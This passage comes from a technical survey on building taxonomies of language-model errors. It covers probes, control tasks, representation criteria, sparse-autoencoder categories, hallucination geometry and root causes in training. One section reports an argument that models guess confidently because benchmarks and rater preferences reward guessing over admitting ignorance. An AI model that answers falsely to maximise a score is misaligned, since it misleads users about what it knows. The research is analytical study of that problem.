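Subhnil and colleagues used another classifier to try to distinguish capability gaps from single-step failures. Its inputs came from a transcoder, a network that approximates one of the model's MLP layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.721, which beat the strongest baseline by 0.055 and passed the test. For the smaller model, the advantage was 0.049, just short of passing. When the same kind of classifier used hidden states instead, it scored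 0.646 on the larger model, below the baseline's 0.666.

The transcoder computes its features from the model's own activations, so it adds no outside information about the problem. It probably makes existing information easier for a simple classifier to use. Subhnil and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from its much larger number of features. If they had used only hidden states, they might have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish the two types at all.

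The probes were also poor at finding the step at which a trace became unrecoverable. That step usually comes late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. In the smaller model, a probe trained on the labelled steps came within two steps of the right one for 46.3% of single-step failures, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The hidden states may still contain the answer, because the labels were noisy and, for about half the traces, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one.

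### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself. With enough training data, a powerful probe can produce answers that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes for part-of-speech tagging. Each probe used a word's hidden state from ELMo, an early language model, to classify the word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

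For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Bank" might always count as an adverb, for example, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

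| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network is nearly as accurate on nonsense tags. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

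Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that has memorised each word's usual tag.

Control tasks are harder to design for errors. Assigning each word a random tag works because the same words appear in the training and test data. If each trivia question appears only once, random labels can't carry over to the test, and even a probe that memorises heavily will score at chance. The random labels have to be assigned by something that recurs, such as the subject or wording of the question.

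*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state will succeed in a patching test. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't beat it by using position alone. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

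Subhnil and colleagues also found a sign of memorisation. In their main experiment, no problem appeared in both the training and the test data. When they allowed different traces of the same problem to appear in both, the adjusted gap between single-step failures and near misses in the smaller model rose from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points, which would have passed their 8-point minimum.

Two papers question the reasoning behind control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. It therefore questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing for a task is the same as learning it, so researchers should use the best probe they can train.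 It also shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's hidden states contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

If hidden states preserve the input text, it is almost trivial that they "contain" any category someone could work out from it, including whether a sentence has an even number of letters. Control tasks are still useful for showing how easily a simple probe can extract the information. But they don't detect a problem like the one Sahoo and colleagues found, because a probe can be highly selective and still rely on the format of the task.

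### When a hidden state represents something

Philosophers have tried to say what is needed, beyond a successful probe, for a model's hidden states to represent a property. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria and a test for each. Its examples are mostly linguistic. The last column of the table below applies the criteria to single-step failures.

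| Criterion | Test | Possible result for single-step failures |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the hidden states carry information about the property | Train a probe that succeeds on new cases | The probe recognises traces that have become unrecoverable |
| Use: the model uses this information in its task | Reduce the information and see whether the output gets worse | The model goes back to correct its reasoning less often |
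| Misrepresentation: a hidden state can be wrong about the property | Correct the information and see whether the output improves | The model abandons a hopeless line of reasoning that it would have continued |

The tests for use and misrepresentation require that the intervention leave information about other properties roughly unchanged and that the output change in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead switched to "was", the output might be worse for the task, but this would not show that the model had used the removed information.

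Subhnil and colleagues' probe results bear only on the information criterion. Testing whether the model uses the difference between a near miss and a single-step failure would require changing that information and observing how the model continues.

Misrepresentation could explain some errors. In one of Harding's examples, a model judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state to represent a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. But a model can also make mistakes without misrepresenting anything. When it answers "Caerleon", its hidden states may correctly represent Blaenavon as the answer while a later step selects the wrong town.

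Other philosophical accounts leave out the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has criteria that correspond to information and use, but considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also prefers a general account to Harding's, in which a state represents something only relative to a task. Relativity to a task may be an advantage for studying errors, since a model could use an error signal when it solves equations but not when it answers trivia questions.

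Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Passing the tests is also a matter of degree, because nobody can check every probe or every other property that an intervention might disturb.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes information from a model to test whether the model uses it. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this until new linear probes fail. If the model then does its task less well, it may have been using the information. However, deleting directions can also harm the model in other ways. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random deletions harmed the model's performance more than the 2020 method did. Two methods that remove information more precisely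 did not have this problem.

An intervention can also remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) has the subtitle "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Ying and colleagues show one reason for caution, since they removed a direction for truth and then found others that also worked. If a model behaves normally after such a removal, it may be using the information that remains.

Harding's conditions also help to weigh the evidence in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that its error signal is not causal. Four interventions failed to correct the errors. One copied hidden states from correct reasoning into wrong reasoning, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. This must have disturbed much more than the error signal, so it is poor evidence that the signal has no effect on the model's answers. It does show that this method can fail to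 correct an answer even when the error signal is easy to read.

Failure to decode something is also weak evidence that it has no effect. Subhnil and colleagues cite Nadaf (2026), who tested 72 combinations of task and model. In five, adding a direction to the hidden states steered the output even though none of three methods, including a probe, could decode the answer.

### What probes are good for

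The main practical argument for probes is that they save computation. To label a wrong trace of 20 steps, Subhnil and colleagues' basic procedure tests 12 points with eight rollouts each, or 96 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens. A trained probe reads hidden states that the model has already computed. Researchers can also train many probes on one set of stored hidden states, as Harding notes, so checking for other properties that might explain a result takes little extra computation.

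*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared four ways of detecting errors in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on consumer hardware. It reports that a linear probe can separate truthful from hallucinated answers, and that the best layers were in similar places across model families (layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen).

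On some tasks, probes outperform text-only detectors by much more than Subhnil and colleagues found. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probes beat a detector that used only the surface of the text by 0.20 in AUROC. They already reached 0.79 at the first step of reasoning, before any error had been written. Part of that early signal may reflect how hard the problem is, but someone who only wants a warning doesn't need to know what the probe is responding to.

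Harding distinguishes two uses of a probe. The first is to stand in for the way the rest of the model reads a hidden state. The claim that a probe does this is strong and needs support from interventions. The second is to show where in the model a property is easy to read. Intervening on every layer and token takes a lot of compute, so researchers can use a probe, which takes much less, to narrow the search to a few places. They can then change the hidden states there to see whether the model's answers change.

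## What a taxonomy built from internal states would require

Most of the internal categories described so far began with a label or threshold that researchers had chosen, such as whether blocking attention changed an answer. Researchers could instead group the hidden states first and find out afterwards what the errors in each group have in common. This would take five steps:

1. Collect errors from one model, along with correct answers for comparison.
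2. Choose the layers and tokens whose hidden states to record.
3. Group the recorded states with a method that receives no information about types of error.
4. Describe what the members of each group have in common.
5. Test the groups and their descriptions on new errors.

Reference answers would still decide which outputs count as errors, but the hidden states would determine how those errors divide into types.

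### A worked method for reasoning steps

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, applied most of this procedure to reasoning steps, both right and wrong. They studied nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. The models worked through 12,102 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which gave 430,122 sentences of reasoning.

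For each sentence, the researchers averaged the hidden states of its tokens at one layer to get a single list of numbers, *x*. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages:

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*₁)),

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂.

The list *z* has one number per feature, and TopK sets all but the three largest to zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close as possible to *x*, and this goal does not refer to kinds of reasoning.

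Autoencoders for language models usually have thousands of features, but Venhoff and colleagues limited theirs to between 5 and 50. With so few, the features have to capture the differences that account for most of the variation between sentences. Each feature can then serve as a category, and a sentence belongs to the category of its most active feature.

Venhoff and colleagues trained autoencoders at six layers and ten sizes for each model. To name a category, they gave a language model the 100 sentences that most strongly activated the corresponding feature and 100 random sentences from the same group. Another language model rated each taxonomy on whether the descriptions were good enough to classify sentences, how well sentences fitted their categories, and how distinct the categories were. The researchers used these ratings to choose among the autoencoders. The ratings levelled off at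 around 10 to 20 categories, and the final taxonomies had 5 to 15.

As a check, a person described the 15 categories for one 7-billion-parameter model without seeing the generated names. Eight descriptions matched the names, six matched in part and one did not match. The person named one category "Calculate physical properties", while the language model had called it "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues prefer the generated names because they describe the function of the reasoning, but their prompt had asked for names that do this. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues similarly told a language model to group errors by missing skill. The instructions can therefore shape how a group is interpreted even when hidden states determine which sentences are in it.

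The ratings also bring human judgement back into the choice of taxonomy. If two autoencoders fit the hidden states equally well, the one whose groups are easier to describe in words will be chosen. That is reasonable for a taxonomy people have to use, but it favours categories they already have words for.

### Replacing reasoning steps with errors

Sentences are a suitable unit for studying reasoning, but an error may be a single name. Averaging the hidden states for "Caerleon" with those for the rest of its sentence could hide whatever marks the name as wrong. For short factual answers, the exact answer tokens would be better. For long reasoning, researchers would first have to find the step that went wrong, and Subhnil and colleagues' probes were no better at this than a simple rule.

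A more serious problem is that an autoencoder captures whatever varies most in its input. Wrong answers to trivia questions probably vary most by subject, so the groups might be geography, sport and film. To reduce this effect, researchers could pair each wrong answer with a correct answer from the same model to the same question, subtract one hidden state from the other, and group the differences. Much of the information about the subject should cancel out. However, this would exclude questions that the model always gets wrong.

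Sparsity can also hide what distinguishes one error from another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified hidden state that combines a constant signal with variation spread over many directions. If the constant signal has a strength of 1 and the variation has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, each of those directions has a typical strength of only 0.1. An autoencoder that keeps only the few largest numbers will keep the constant signal and lose most of the variation. If the constant signal were a habit such as hedging, and the variation reflected different causes of error, the autoencoder would mostly capture the hedging.

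It is unclear whether anyone has carried out all five steps on errors, since companies could do so for their own models without publishing the results. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to find categories without labels, but for reasoning behaviours rather than errors. Several published studies carry out some of the steps.

- *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) clustered hidden states from right and wrong answers and found no obvious pattern, although two clusters seemed to have slightly more wrong answers. Each wrong answer supplied hidden states from 5 layers and each right answer from 32, so even this difference may only reflect which layers the study included.
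- *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) found a cluster associated with prompts that nearly always lead to made-up answers. One such prompt began a sentence about a fictitious "Edict of Valstrom", and 19 of 20 continuations were false. The paper calls this the "narrative cluster", which suggests that it may reflect the style of the prompts as well as the kind of error.
- *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the features of a sparse autoencoder help to group a model's systematic errors, but people have to say which group some of the errors belong to.

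*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) starts from human categories of error, taken from research on aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain damage), and measures how close they are inside models that combine language and vision. A patient who sees a picture of a cat might say "dog" (a semantic error), "hat" (a formal error, which sounds like the right word) or "rat" (a mixed error). The researchers disturbed the models to produce errors and compared six measures of the models' internal states. Mixed errors were 0.281 units from semantic errors and 2.80 from formal ones, which suggests that mixed errors are semantic errors that happen to sound like the right word.

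In the same study, types of error with similar internal measures tended to occur under the same disturbances, with a correlation of −0.921 between distance in these measures and co-occurrence. If the measures describe each disturbance rather than each error, some of this correlation is automatic, because errors that occur under the same disturbance would share its measures. Comparing individual errors within a single disturbance would avoid this problem.

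### A geometric taxonomy that failed part of its test

Researchers can also propose internal types from theory and check whether real outputs fit them. In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), Matic Korun proposed three types of hallucination based on clusters of tokens with related meanings.

| Type | What goes wrong | Expected position | Prompt meant to cause it |
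|---|---|---|---|
| Center-drift | The context is weak and the output drifts towards generic words | Weakly attached to clusters, near the centre | "It is" |
| Wrong-well convergence | The model commits to a coherent but unsuitable cluster | Strongly attached to a cluster | "The bank announced record levels of" |
| Coverage gap | The prompt combines ideas that the training text never combined | Not close to any cluster | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

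To test the types, Korun (*From Prerequisites to Predictions*, 2026) wrote 15 prompts for each and had GPT-2-small continue every prompt by 60 tokens. He repeated this 20 times with different random sampling. He examined each token's static embedding (the fixed list of numbers that represents it before the model processes any context) and the last layer's hidden state.

No measure distinguished center-drift from wrong-well prompts in more than 3 of the 20 runs. Coverage-gap prompts differed mainly in the norm (magnitude) of their vectors. Their static embeddings had a larger norm than those of wrong-well prompts, and the difference was statistically significant in 18 runs, or 14 after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the last layer, their norm was the smallest of the three types in 19 runs, but the difference from either other type was significant in no more than 4.

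Korun also sorted tokens into three zones based on the predicted positions. On average, 29.5% of tokens fell in the expected zone with static embeddings and 18.5% with hidden states. He compares the first figure with a chance level of 33%, which is too high because many tokens fell in no zone. If prompt type made no difference and the zones kept their overall shares, the figures would be about 28% and 17.5%. The zones therefore did slightly better than chance, but not well enough to classify anything.

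The prompts also may not have caused the intended errors. As Korun acknowledges, nobody labelled the outputs as hallucinations. The prompt "It is" has many acceptable continuations, so the experiment mainly shows whether three kinds of prompt produce different internal states. The coverage-gap prompts also contain rare or invented words, which could explain their unusual norms.

The statistics hold a warning for anyone who clusters hidden states. Each type had about 900 tokens but only 15 prompts, and tokens that follow the same prompt are not independent. If *m* tokens from each prompt have an average correlation of ρ, then *n* tokens provide roughly as much information as

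*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the 900 tokens would be worth about 130. Korun found that tests on individual tokens gave significant results 4 to 16 times as often as tests on the average for each prompt. In the most extreme case, the token test was significant in 80% of runs and the prompt test in 5%, which is about what one would expect if there were no difference at all.

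### What whitening changed

In the last layer of GPT-2-small, hidden states all point in nearly the same direction, so differences in their angles are tiny. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, tried to make these differences easier to measure. Whitening subtracts the average hidden state μ from each hidden state *h* and rescales the main directions of variation so that they all count equally:

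*w*ᵢ = (*h* − μ) · *v*ᵢ / √(λᵢ + ε).

Here *v*ᵢ is one direction, λᵢ is the variance along it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. Korun kept 256 directions and increased the number of prompts to 30 per type.

After whitening, wrong-well prompts had the highest average similarity to their nearest cluster (0.180), followed by center-drift prompts (0.172) and coverage-gap prompts (0.168), the order the theory predicts. After correction, wrong-well prompts differed significantly from coverage-gap prompts in 8 of 20 runs and from center-drift prompts in only 3. Which type looks distinctive depends on the measure, since coverage-gap prompts had stood out by norm, but by similarity they were close to center-drift prompts and wrong-well prompts stood out.

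Another measure, the entropy of a token's similarities to the clusters, had looked even better with the original 15 prompts per type, differing significantly between the types in 90% of runs. With 30 prompts per type, that fell to 5%. All 20 runs had used the same prompts, so repeating the runs could not show that the result depended on those prompts.

Korun suggests that GPT-2-small is too small to represent the difference between center-drift and wrong-well convergence. He tested whether the difference was hidden in certain groups of directions and found no sign of it. But he did not test a larger model, and the two types may not be distinct in any model. All these results come from one researcher's work on a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

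### Features that change from one run to the next

Dictionary size, the number of features an autoencoder may learn, can change the categories even when the model and dataset are fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from the larger autoencoders to the smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so it had been missing information.

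A second autoencoder, trained on the features of the first, split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so the original feature was not atomic.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it can then represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two. The same could happen with three subjects and three ways of failing. The small autoencoder might have a feature for "failed recall", while the larger one would have separate features for failed recall in history, geography and sport.

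The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets those values. They matched the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 and two methods of matching agreed. Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Many of the others still had clear, accurate descriptions, so a convincing description does not show that a feature would appear again in another run.

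Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Features that nearly always reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct hidden states and predict the next token, even after allowing for how often they were active.

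Individually, the unstable features seldom reappeared, but together they covered a similar region of the hidden states in every run, so they were not pure noise. Two arrows at right angles on a sheet of paper can describe any point on it, and turning both together gives another pair that works equally well. Similarly, two autoencoders may find the same region but divide it into different features. If the traces of an error lie in such a region, the region may be a sound category while any finer types within it are arbitrary.

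Keeping only stable features would simplify a taxonomy but could remove rare errors. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias towards frequent patterns in tests on artificial data with known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

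Changing the training method can also improve stability. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports much greater stability across seeds for two kinds of autoencoder. It also attributes the stability of a rival method to its runs sharing the same starting values, so a fair test has to vary those values. Good performance is not enough to show stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

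Small autoencoders may avoid much of the problem. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature autoencoder with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. That supports their method, though they tested only one model, layer and size. They also report that features within a single autoencoder often had cosine similarities near 1. If this was true of the autoencoders in the stability test, even features with different meanings could pass the 0.7 threshold for a match. It was probably not true of all those autoencoders, because the average similarity between matched features was 0.886. The matching rate still needs to be compared with how often different features from the same run pass the threshold.

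Stable features can still be meaningless, so a taxonomy also needs a random control. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or restricted to stay near them. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how easy their features were to interpret (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features identified concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and how well they allowed targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72). One version was not entirely random, because its features could still move within about 37 degrees of their random starting directions. Even so, a taxonomy has weak support if it does no better on these tests than a restricted autoencoder.

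### Seven requirements

The table sets out what an internal taxonomy of errors should achieve, how to test it, and what would count as failure.

| Requirement | Test | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sort new errors from the same model | Many errors fit no group, or most fall into one vague group |
| Stability across methods | Repeat the grouping with other seeds, dictionary sizes and clustering methods | Errors that share a group in one version are often apart in another |
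| Gain over output-only baselines | Predict a useful outcome with and without the internal groups | The groups add nothing to text, token probabilities and repeated answers |
| Causal effect | Alter the pattern that defines a group, and make random changes of equal size | Random changes work as well, or the alteration affects all groups alike |
| Prediction of remedies | Try several remedies on new errors from every group | Choosing a remedy by group works no better than using the best one throughout |
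| Transfer to new tasks | Apply the finished groups to tasks that played no part in building them | The groups mainly identify the task |
| Comparison of models | Give two models the same questions and match their groups | The groups match no better than shuffled ones |

High coverage figures can be misleading. Pham and colleagues' clusters covered most of the written criticisms they were built from, but about 10,700 of the roughly 26,000 clustered criticisms were in a single cluster, "Formal Logical Fallacy", which needed a second round of clustering. Researchers who propose a taxonomy should report the size of its largest group as well as the share of errors it leaves out.

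A taxonomy's stability depends more on which errors are grouped together than on the directions of the features. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of errors that two versions of the taxonomy both put together or both keep apart, and corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. It works even when one version uses an autoencoder and the other uses k-means clustering. Testing different methods is important because Subhnil and colleagues found, using probes, that the same hidden states can support opposite orderings of failures.

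The output-only baseline should be as strong as possible. *FailureScope* (2026), for example, clusters tasks largely by which models fail them, without using hidden states. To test the clusters, it shuffles each model's passes and failures among the tasks 1,000 times. This preserves the model's overall pass rate but breaks any link with other models' failures. The real clusters were much better defined than those from the shuffled data. An internal taxonomy should predict something that groups like these do not, such as which errors will persist when a user rewords the question.

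Venhoff and colleagues' work shows what causal evidence might look like. They trained one steering vector for each category of reasoning and applied the vectors to the base model, the version without the extra training in reasoning. Whenever the base model and the reasoning model disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder picked a category from the reasoning model's hidden state, and the matching vector steered the base model. They measured success as

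recovery = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy).

For one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, steering raised accuracy from 63.9% to 75.7%, which closed about 50% of the gap to the reasoning model's 87.6%. For models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average. In control experiments on two of these models, choosing the category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, so the choice of category mattered. Random vectors made the base model worse.

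This does not show that the autoencoder found the best categories. The vectors were trained on the reasoning model's own next tokens, so another consistent way of dividing the text might also have worked. A stricter control would group the same positions by subject, train a vector for each subject, and compare how much of the gap each set of vectors recovers. The taxonomies' ratings also do not predict how well steering works. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning had taxonomies with similar ratings, but steering recovered only about 11% of the gap between them and their base models. Venhoff and colleagues think these models had learned kinds of reasoning that their base models lacked.

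A causal test of an error group should reduce the errors in that group while leaving other groups and correct answers mostly unchanged. Simhi and colleagues used steering to compare groups that they had defined by the model's answers, not by its hidden states.

Predicting remedies is the requirement with the clearest practical value. Suppose two groups each contain 100 errors. Supplying a document corrects 60 errors in group A and 20 in group B, while rewording the question corrects 15 in A and 50 in B. Using documents for everything corrects 80 errors, but choosing a remedy for each group corrects 110. If documents had instead corrected 60 and 40, and rewording 30 and 20, documents would be the better choice for both groups. The taxonomy would then show which errors are harder to fix, but not how to fix them. (These numbers are invented.)

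Transfer is a problem even for the worked method. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, yet Venhoff and colleagues found that their taxonomies leaned towards mathematics and often had categories for numerical calculation. A taxonomy of errors built on the same questions might work poorly on summaries or legal advice. Testing it on tasks left out when building it, and not just on new questions from the same tasks, would show whether this happens.

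Comparing models is difficult because the numbers in their hidden states have no common meaning, and the hidden states may differ in length. Researchers can instead match groups by the questions they contain. If both taxonomies group together the same questions that both models got wrong, the groups may correspond. A shuffling test like the one in *FailureScope* could show whether the agreement exceeds chance. However, Simhi and colleagues found that models with the same knowledge mostly fail on different questions, so researchers may need a very large set of questions to find enough shared errors.

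## Root causes and the standards that make an answer an error

An internal taxonomy could meet all seven requirements and still miss the root causes of errors, because a trained model's hidden states themselves result from its weights and the text it is processing. To explain why the weights favour Caerleon over Blaenavon, researchers have to look at how the developers trained the model.

### From the training data to a wrong answer

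The table follows the "Caerleon" answer from the training data to the model's output. The middle column lists possible contributions to this error, since nobody has traced it.

| Stage | Possible contribution | Classification that uses this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Few texts connect Blaenavon with the subject of the question | Definitions that compare an output with the training data |
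| Training objective and grading | Guessing earns a better score than admitting ignorance | None of the taxonomies described so far |
| Weights | The link to Caerleon is stronger than the link to Blaenavon | Categories of stored knowledge, usually inferred from answers or hidden states |
| Hidden states | The late layers select Caerleon | Internal taxonomies |
| Decoding | Sampling turns a high probability into 29 answers out of 30 | Behavioural taxonomies |
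| Printed answer | "Caerleon" conflicts with an encyclopaedia | Human-centred taxonomies |

Hidden states are therefore an important but intermediate cause. The last hidden state in the final layer determines the probability of every possible next token, so anyone with that state and the model's output step could calculate those probabilities without the training data. But they couldn't tell whether adding a document to the training data would have prevented the error. Which cause counts as the root also depends on what someone can change. A developer can change the training data, while a user can usually change only the prompt.

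### Explanations that start with training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains errors without referring to hidden states. It uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors. The model can act as a judge by accepting any answer whose probability is above a threshold, which they set at 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. They prove that

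error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ.

The term δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the answers it accepts and those answers' share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small.

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers in the formula is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the answers in the test set, it must give wrong birthdays at least 19% of the time.

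Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, and for such facts, counts in the training data give a more direct estimate of the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. The exact theorem subtracts three correction terms. One depends on the number of possible wrong answers, one shrinks as the dataset grows, and the third is δ. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 18%.

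This is a counterexample to the claim that finding root causes requires internal categories. Someone who could count the facts in the training data could explain a minimum error rate, and perhaps lower it by adding documents, without examining the model's internals. The explanation doesn't depend on the model's architecture either. Earlier research reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026) is consistent with this, since it found that models are more likely to invent information about concepts that are rarer in the training data.

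However, the theorem is about error rates, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular wrong birthday is a random guess or the birthday of someone with a similar name. Evidence from inside the model might help to distinguish the two.

Other errors are easier to understand if we know how the model represents its input. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which obscure the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. This case gives Orgad and colleagues some support, though the developers chose the division into tokens before training, and discovering it doesn't require a probe.

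### Why guessing survives further training

Developers train models further after pretraining, often to reduce errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist despite this training because of how people grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

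Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 30% chance of being right would gain 0.3 points on average by guessing under ordinary grading, but would lose 6 under this rule.

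In a summary of the work, OpenAI, which employed three of the four authors, says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but don't directly cause hallucinations. The incentives affect a model only if developers train it, or choose between versions of it, to improve its scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how incentives can affect a model more directly. Human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can reward a fluent but invented answer more than an admission of ignorance.

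The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but not that any particular model learned to guess for this reason. A direct test would train two copies of a model, changing only how graders treat "I don't know". Kim and colleagues showed that models can decline far more often than usual when an instruction invites that answer, but their experiment doesn't show where the habit of guessing came from.

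If the grading account is right, one root cause is a scoring rule, which is outside the model. Evidence from inside the model could still show how the rule affected it, for example by showing that the model represents its uncertainty but answers anyway.

### Consistency with the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats factual accuracy as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but *HalluLens* doesn't count it as a hallucination.

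They argue that the two problems need different remedies. Declining to answer prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while supplying documents can improve accuracy. They also note that factual accuracy requires an authority outside the model, whereas one can define hallucination "internally with respect to the model". By "internally" they mean relative to the training data and the input, not to hidden states.

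Under this definition, a model that repeats a false claim from a website in its training data is not hallucinating. Like Hajji and colleagues, Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this stand-in as imperfect for long answers. For knowledge outside the training data, Bang and colleagues ask about things that don't exist, such as a bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse.

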